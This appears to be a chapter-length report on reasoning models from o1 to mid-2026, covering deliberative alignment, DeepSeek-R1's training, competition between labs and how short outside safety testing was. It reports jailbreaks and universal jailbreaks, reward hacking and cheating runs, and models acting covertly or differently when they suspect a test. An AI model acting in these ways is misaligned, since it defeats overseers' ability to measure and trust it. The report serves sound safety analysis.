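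When OpenAI released the full o1, the analyst Dylan Patel noticed that it scored below o1-preview on many of the tests in its system card, and asked what OpenAI had done to make it worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon answered that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better. When asked why OpenAI didn't redo the tests, Roon said that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more system cards, and that these tests were meant more to certify that a model wasn't dangerous than to measure its abilities.

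Mowshowitz objected that testing a weaker model cannot certify a stronger one. The system card rated o1 low for hacking and autonomy, and medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Medium was the highest rating that still allowed a release. Mowshowitz did not think o1 deserved a high rating in any category, but feared that the same mistakes could let a more dangerous model through later. He asked OpenAI on December 11 which results applied to the released o1, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

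Mowshowitz also assumed that METR had tested the final model. The METR researcher pointed out that it hadn't, as the system card disclosed. So neither METR nor the two institutes had tested the version that customers got. Nobody showed that the released o1 was dangerous, and Roon's explanation was informal and came from one employee. But his explanation is still unusually direct evidence that speed affected a lab's safety reporting.

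### OpenAI's case that reasoning makes models safer

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that better reasoning can improve safety. Earlier chatbots had to answer at once, and because they had never learned the text of the safety rules, they had to infer them from examples of good and bad answers. A reasoning model can recall the rules and work out how they apply before it answers.

To train such a model, OpenAI started with a reasoning model that had been trained to be helpful but had seen no safety data. It gave this model the relevant rules along with each prompt, and had it write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which could also see the rules, graded the results so that OpenAI could drop the weak ones. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the rules without seeing them. Zelikman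 and colleagues had used hints in much the same way. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from the second model.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes a request in a simple code, asking how to take payments that the police can't trace, and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the trick, reviews the policy on helping people break the law, and then refuses.

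o1-preview did better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's safety testing. On difficult prompts, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), it responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. On an academic test that counts only the most effective tenth of jailbreaks for each prompt, o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. o1-preview also correctly handled 97.6% of harmless requests such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), up from 92.4% for GPT-4o, even though making a model stricter usually makes it refuse more of these requests.

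Deliberative alignment is a counterexample to the race model's assumption that safety always comes at the expense of capability, since the same advance improved both. But the safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it would scheme or what a thief could do with its weights. The o1 system card also reported that in a public contest to break models' safeguards, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed this to o1 giving better answers once someone had got past its defenses, so in this case greater capability made the failures worse.

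The method also fits poorly with OpenAI's reason for hiding the chain of thought. In September, OpenAI said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies if it wanted to use that text for monitoring, but in December it described training o1 on chains of thought that cited those policies. Teaching a model to recall rules is milder than punishing it for writing down a bad intention, but it still shapes the text that OpenAI hoped would be a candid record of the model's reasoning.

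### The o3 preview

OpenAI published this work on December 20, the day it previewed o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3's score on its puzzles rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, or roughly 1.6 points for each doubling. ARC Prize now estimates that the lower score cost about $27 a puzzle, down from an earlier estimate of $200, and that the higher score cost about $4,560 a puzzle. A person charged about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on most of ARC Prize's public practice puzzles.

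During the preview, OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply for early access to its next models. In *Early access for safety testing*, it asked them to build new evaluations or to demonstrate under controlled conditions how reasoning models could cause serious harm. OpenAI said this would not replace its formal testing. Applications closed on January 10, 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to launch o3-mini around the end of that month. A researcher who got access on the closing date would have had about three weeks with o3-mini before it came out, twice as long as METR had with o1-preview.

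## DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of reasoning models, January to August 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, eleven days before OpenAI launched o3-mini. Unlike OpenAI with o1, DeepSeek let users read R1's chain of thought, described how it had trained the model, and published the weights, so any lab could study and copy R1.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a text-prediction model that it had trained on web pages and e-books. Its researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). So they first applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base without such examples, which produced an experimental model called R1-Zero.

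Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A program scores each answer by a fixed rule. For a math problem, it compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases. An answer also earns credit for putting its reasoning between the right markers.
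3. The program compares each score with the group's average.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group.

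Suppose the question is the earlier counting problem, whose answer is 41. The model writes eight answers. The two right ones score 1 and the six wrong ones score 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If all eight answers earn the credit for format, it doesn't change the advantages, because it raises every score and the mean by the same amount.

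If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is about +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Before this training, DeepSeek's model scored 15.6% on the AIME math exam. A group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of including a right answer to a problem the model solves at that rate, but the chance is under 2% for a problem it solves one time in a thousand.

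In step 4, the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the average of this quantity over the group:

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability that the adjusted model would write answer *i*, divided by the probability when it was written. Raising the ratio for a right answer increases the quantity, and so does lowering it for a wrong one. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much one lucky answer can add to the quantity. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over a long run.

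The usual algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the final score from a half-finished answer. This takes a lot of memory, and the score is hard to predict when the model may change course partway through. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average score. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement describes a test on math problems in which PPO came close to GRPO, but only after careful tuning.

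R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Both were slightly higher than the scores OpenAI had reported for o1. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in the run.

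But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at tasks such as writing. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then ran GRPO again, with an extra reward for sticking to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted to get a chain of thought that people could follow. DeepSeek next trained on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety.

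No simple rule can score helpfulness or safety, so DeepSeek trained neural networks to do it. It had avoided such graders for math and code because models learn to exploit the graders' flaws, a problem known as reward hacking. In one experiment with the helpfulness grader, the model's reward kept rising while it got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used these graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final round.

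The safety grader scored R1's chain of thought as well as its answer. Scoring the chain of thought could make it less useful for monitoring, as OpenAI had warned when it released o1.

### What publication did to OpenAI's lead

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of this, R1's own training for $82,000, and creating examples for $10,000. The total excludes DeepSeek's trials on a smaller model and, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out, about $6 million for the base model. Even so, a lab that already had a good base model could now add reasoning for a small fraction of that model's cost.

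R1's release sent American stock prices down sharply. *Open-weight models*, a page listing the research group Epoch AI's work on the subject, describes R1 as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. By September, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

According to press reports, researchers at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying the models' reasoning, but acknowledged that V3-Base's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it said it had not added on purpose. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for Nature, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had not copied, but he thought other labs' attempts to replicate the method showed that it probably worked without copying. If so, OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning protected its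 lead for only a few months.

OpenAI already had rivals in reasoning models, but R1 made it easier for others to build them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all later work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples to train six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, the smallest of which had 1.5 billion weights.

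A week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", publicly acknowledging that a competitor's release would speed up OpenAI's own. But OpenAI had already planned to release o3-mini at the end of January, so R1 may not have changed that date.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a smaller lead and more competitors usually both increase the danger. But their model leaves out a benefit of publishing R1, which is that outside researchers could run it, retrain it and look for its weaknesses. Tunstall argued that without this kind of openness, it is very hard to evaluate whether a system poses risks. Peer review also led DeepSeek to clarify points about R1's safety eight months after the release.

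### How the other labs responded

Google DeepMind built reasoning into its main Gemini models and competed partly on price. In ARC Prize's mid-2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 33% of the puzzles for less than 4 cents each, a little over half of o3's score at less than a tenth of the cost. For harder problems, Google offered a mode called Deep Think. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that the model explores several solutions at once and can combine them before it answers, instead of following a single chain. Google also worked separately on formal proofs. One of its systems, AlphaProof, described in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind), learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check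 every step. This allows exact scoring of whole proofs, not just final answers, but in 2024 experts had to translate each problem into Lean, and the computation took two to three days.

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that could answer at once or think first, rather than a separate reasoning model. Developers could set how many tokens it spent on thinking. Anthropic said it had focused less on competition problems and more on the work businesses wanted done, especially coding. On the same day, it released Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs a programmer's code. ARC Prize found that Claude kept to its thinking budget better than Gemini did. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4 solved only 36% of the standard puzzles but had the best score, 8.6%, on a harder set.

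xAI bet on scale. For Grok 4, released on July 9, 2025, it spent about as much computation on reinforcement learning as labs normally spend on text prediction, using a cluster of 200,000 chips, according to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025). It also collected checkable problems from many fields beyond math and code, and trained the model to use a browser and run programs. A costlier version, Grok 4 Heavy, runs several agents on a problem in parallel. Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, put its computation for reinforcement learning at ten times that of any rival model, as R&D World reported. Grok 4 came out without a system card, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

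Grok 4's extra computation gave xAI little or no lead. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 125 times as much computation as the May 2025 update of R1, though it labels the estimate speculative. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests, Grok 4 scored 147 and R1 scored 142. OpenAI's o3, released three months before Grok 4, also scored 147. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 150 with perhaps an eighth of the computation Grok 4 took. The differences between these scores are within the margins of error.

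Meta had no reasoning model at first. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, and the Maverick version solved 4% of ARC Prize's standard puzzles and none of the harder ones. That summer, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to run a new superintelligence laboratory. Meta had been the best-known American developer of open models, but it offers Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only through its own service. OpenAI, by contrast, released gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, its first open-weight language model since 2019.

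By August 2025, the labs compared as follows:

| Lab | Method | Product focus | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought | ChatGPT, coding agents | Main models closed; gpt-oss open |
| Google DeepMind | Reasoning built into Gemini; parallel exploration in Deep Think; formal proofs in AlphaProof | Google's own products, low-cost models, mathematics | Gemini closed; smaller Gemma models open |
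| Anthropic | One model with adjustable thinking | Coding and agents | Closed |
| xAI | Very large reinforcement learning runs; parallel agents | Chatbot with live search of X and the web | Grok 4 closed |
| Meta | Llama 4 without reasoning training; research on world models | Assistants in Meta's apps | Open weights |
| DeepSeek | GRPO with scores set by rules | Low-cost general models | Open weights and a published method |

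### Yann LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought all these labs were taking the wrong approach. He believes that planning requires a world model, which predicts how an action will change a situation, and that a system cannot learn a good one from text alone.

One of LeCun's arguments is about errors. If a language model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step, and never recovers, its chance of getting through *n* steps is

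$$(1-e)^n$$

A model with an error rate of 1% per step would get through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, and reinforcement learning rewards the habit of catching mistakes. R1-Zero's growing use of words such as "wait" suggests that it learned to catch its own. The argument is therefore much weaker against reasoning models than against earlier chatbots.

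Meta released V-JEPA 2, an example of LeCun's approach, in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. It predicts a list of numbers that summarizes what is happening, rather than individual pixels, most of which show irrelevant detail such as the movement of leaves. Meta then trained a version of it on 62 hours of video from robot arms to also teach it the effect of each movement.

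To plan, the system turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into summaries, *s* and *g*. It then searches for the actions that minimize

$$\lVert P(s, a_1, \dots, a_T) - g \rVert$$

Here *P* is the summary that the model predicts after the actions $a_1$ to $a_T$, so the formula measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again. In laboratories that were not in the model's training data, robot arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time.

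LeCun also argues that such a system would be easier to control, because its designers could add safety limits to the quantity it minimizes. But they would have to express those limits in terms of the model's internal summaries, and evaluators would have no chain of thought to read.

LeCun's case is stronger for robots than for mathematics or software, where language models have kept improving quickly. They have also made progress in physical reasoning. Scores on Epoch AI's test of models using photos of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026. But understanding a photo is much easier than moving a robot's hand, so the results do not settle the dispute. In November 2025, LeCun announced plans to leave Meta and start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build world models.

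### The race to announce an Olympiad medal

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested an experimental model on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Only 67 of the 630 students won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

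Google had entered officially, and the contest's graders marked its model's proofs. OpenAI had not entered, and asked three former medalists to grade its model's work. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, July 19, after the closing ceremony, and published the proofs. Google waited until Monday, July 21, to announce its result, and by then OpenAI had received most of the attention.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects the dispute that followed over the timing of the announcements. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had respected the IMO board's request to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, said that the companies working with the IMO had agreed on July 16 to announce nothing before July 28. Noam Brown of OpenAI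 replied that an IMO board member had asked the company only to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had done so. He added that OpenAI had earlier declined an IMO invitation to a version of the contest in the formal proof language Lean, and that the IMO had never offered it a version in ordinary language.

OpenAI had not joined the official process, so it could announce first without breaking any agreement, while its rivals were bound by the rules they had accepted. One commenter summed up the lesson as "Miss the moment, lose the narrative". A lab that waits for an outside safety test faces a similar disadvantage, although nobody was at risk in the Olympiad.

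Google had waited for the IMO to check its answers. The IMO confirmed that they were correct, but its president, Gregor Dolinar, said that it could not validate the methods, the amount of computation or whether people had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that such details matter because a team of students would also do far better if it had several days per problem, could work together, got hints from its leader, or handed in only its best attempt. Google disclosed that it had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. OpenAI said that its model had used no tools or internet access, but revealed little about how the model worked.

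Both companies presented the results as a major advance. Google's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5 hours that students get for each session, without the translation into Lean that AlphaProof had needed a year earlier. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, said that OpenAI had gone beyond training on answers that are easy to check, because a proof several pages long can't be checked by a simple rule the way a number can. According to Brown, o1 thought for seconds, while OpenAI's new model thought for hours. If the new methods work outside mathematics, there is less reason to think that reinforcement learning helps mainly where a program can score the result.

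Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* is more skeptical. It notes that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad in May. The sixth problem was so hard that the models' failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

### How far behind open models are

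Later estimates of the average gap were close to the four months METR found for R1. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed by three months on average, and its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. The gap seems wider in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months that October.

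The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind. The model looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one set of competition math problems, V4 scored 97% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on material that resembles public tests, even by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 has a more than 90% chance of solving a task that V4 solves half the time.

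All these figures compare publicly available models. Closed labs also have unreleased models, such as the one OpenAI tried on the Olympiad and planned to hold back for many months, so their real lead is larger than these estimates.

The gap is a rough estimate of how long one lab's safety precautions can protect everyone else. If a frontier lab finds that its new model is dangerously good at hacking, it can restrict access and monitor users. An open model with similar skills may follow within four to eight months, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

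## How long safety testing lasted, from GPT-4 to mid-2026

On April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who called this "reckless". The Financial Times's sources thought OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

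OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation does make it quicker to repeat a known test on a new model, but it may miss weaknesses that people can find. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the best one let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks before OpenAI's fixes and 0% afterwards. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. The institute had information about the safeguards that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

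### The record

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (miclchen), lists how long outside testers had with each model for which someone had disclosed a figure. Chen compiled the list with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has figures for two more models, based on the companies' answers to a survey. The table combines both sets of figures with reports by METR and OpenAI.

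| Model | Release | Tester | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | About 6 months | The Decoder |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Chen |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months | Chen |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Chen |
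| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 1 week | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | OpenAI; Chen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 preview | Unnamed outside groups | 3 to 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Unnamed outside groups | More than 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week | Chen |
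| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Chen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Chen |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Four private groups | More than a month | OpenAI |

These figures are only roughly comparable. METR has models attempt software tasks, SecureBio tests their knowledge of biology, and the private groups that tested GPT-5.6 tried to break its safeguards. Some figures count the days on which testers had access, and others count the days they spent working. OpenAI's 15 days for o3 would match METR's three weeks if OpenAI counted only working days.

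Chen inferred the figure for GPT-4o from the date OpenAI's outside experts started work. A lab can also rush its internal tests even when outside testing is long. OpenAI employees told The Washington Post in 2024 that the company had squeezed its own tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week.

Outside groups started testing GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026. OpenAI released the model to a few trusted partners on June 26 and to everyone on July 9. It released the model to the partners first at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). A release to everyone on June 26 would have given the testers 23 days instead of 36.

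Google's figure is for the May 6, 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the public had been using an earlier version since March. The figure therefore doesn't show how long outside testers had before the first release. xAI's figure for Grok 4 is hard to check because the company has not named its testers.

Published testing periods are probably longer than usual, since a lab that gives outsiders only two days has little reason to say so. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

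### Whether competition shortened the tests

The claim that testing fell from months to days relies on GPT-4, which was an unusual case. OpenAI tested it for six months while it had no close rival, which is consistent with the idea that competition shortens tests. But GPT-4 was also a bigger advance than most later releases, and testers had less experience with such models. A single case can't show which of these factors mattered more.

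Testing time has both risen and fallen since 2024. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 eleven months later, even though OpenAI's rivals had largely caught up by then. It then had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK AI Security Institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later.

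A shorter test may be reasonable if a new model is only slightly better than the last. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, which it had tested three months earlier, so it mainly had to check that the new model fit the existing trend. OpenAI similarly says that most of the groups that test its safeguards by attacking them have worked on many launches and don't have to start from scratch.

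But many small improvements can add up to a large one, so METR also estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become over the following six months. Its worst-case projection, which it described as aggressive, was a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and it judged that even 20 hours would be too little for the disasters it was considering. Within three months, a rival lab's model had come close to the projected worst case. METR's central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, on a newer set of tasks.

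The most direct evidence that competition affects testing comes from insiders. The Financial Times' sources blamed pressure from rivals, and an OpenAI employee had earlier cited the pace of progress to explain why the company didn't repeat some of its tests on the final o1. According to Chen, Anthropic acknowledged that it gave the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". Competition is probably one reason why most outside tests last only one to three weeks, but the record doesn't show that tests got shorter as competition increased.

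Besides the outside testing just before a launch, labs run their own tests during training. Google's and Anthropic's safety reports have also become longer, which may reflect either more tests or just fuller descriptions of them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, ran to 120 pages, nearly three times as long as its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier.

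### Late and missing safety reports

Labs normally publish a system card on the day they release a major model. In 2025, three prominent models came out without one:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, describing it as experimental, and published a six-page model card about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 and said that it would not publish a system card, because the model was not at the frontier.
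- xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a model card about six weeks later.

A company that publishes its report late may still have tested the model before release. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished testing Grok 4 before the company began using it widely. If xAI's answer is accurate, Grok 4 had the longest outside test of any 2025 model in the table. But the public had no report on the results for six weeks.

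A lab can also avoid publishing a report by deciding that a model is not advanced enough to need one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Some models don't need a full set of new tests, but without a report, outsiders can't judge whether the lab was right.

Missing safety reports also weaken the trust that Askell and colleagues hoped to build between labs. These reports are one of the few ways a lab can show rivals that it is careful, and a late report arrives after rivals have had to decide how to respond to the release.

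### What testers lose when time is short

Testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run existing tests and try simple prompts, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, build a harness suited to the model, or repeat tests that failed, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR tested o3 only with simple harnesses and expected more work to produce higher scores.

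METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were shorter in practice. METR gives these dates, all in November 2025:

- On November 4, it got access to an early checkpoint.
- On November 7, it got a second checkpoint.
- On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results, and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
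- On November 14, METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report.

METR therefore had about two days to repeat its work before it sent the draft, but it still managed some useful checks. It first measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, and found that leaving out seven faulty tasks would raise this to 3 hours and 28 minutes. An AI monitor flagged 27 runs for possible cheating, and METR's staff judged 14 of them to be real cases. Counting those 14 runs as successes would have raised the original figure to about 3 hours and 50 minutes. None of this would have changed METR's conclusion that the risk was low.

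Other checks were less complete. METR could not run OpenAI's Codex harness on exactly the same tasks as METR's standard harness. It examined only 81 transcripts that included the model's chain of thought, and hoped to analyze the reasoning from all its main tests later.

Charnock and colleagues point out that longer tests have drawbacks too. The lab has to assign staff to help the testers, and the release may slip. Testers who start earlier are also more likely to work on an outdated checkpoint. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most tests. METR came close with GPT-5, getting access four weeks before the release and working on the model for three.

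By July 2026, some testers were getting days instead of weeks to test a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model, with capped usage, so they couldn't run large tests in time. The article doesn't establish how common this was. It gives no figures for particular models, and that same summer OpenAI gave four groups more than a month with GPT-5.6.

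Money is also a problem. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, to build a harder hacking test in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Canal told Axios that his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. When he raised this with one frontier lab, it suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet.

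### Models that recognize tests

More testing time helps less if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on o3 that the company ran with OpenAI. The researchers measured how often the model acted covertly, for example by hiding relevant information. When they deleted the parts of its chain of thought in which it suspected a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

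Running the same test more often would not have revealed this difference. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of cases, the typical random error in an estimate from *n* runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 13.2%, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.34 points after 10,000. With more time, testers could measure this rate more precisely, but their estimate would still be 11 points below the rate Apollo found when the model did not mention a test.

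Testers usually look for evaluation awareness by reading the chain of thought, but a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, and found unstated awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the newer model may notice tests less often or may just mention them less. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test was for in about 70% of samples.

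A short test can also be useless if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo got a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second two days later. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that designing experiments to get around this would take a long time, according to Chen.

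Apollo wants to solve this with deeper access, which would let it read the raw chain of thought, retrain the model, test versions with fewer safeguards, and examine the model's internal states. Anthropic has already used such access on its own models. When it suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehavior became more common. Apollo has a professional interest in more access, but the o3 experiment supports its case because it required editing the model's chain of thought, which outsiders can't do through an ordinary API.

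### Why testers can't insist on better terms

Labs that give outside testers access to a model before release usually do so voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why tests are short, access is limited and costs are high.

OpenAI published parts of its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and need written approval before they publish. Results from unreleased models and the terms of the contract are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind also pays its outside testers, and its own staff rate the severity of the testers'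 findings and write the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Under these terms, a tester that criticizes a lab harshly or asks for another month of testing risks losing access to the next model. The terms don't show that any lab has suppressed a finding, and METR reported no such interference. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for stronger protections. It says testers should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the labs.

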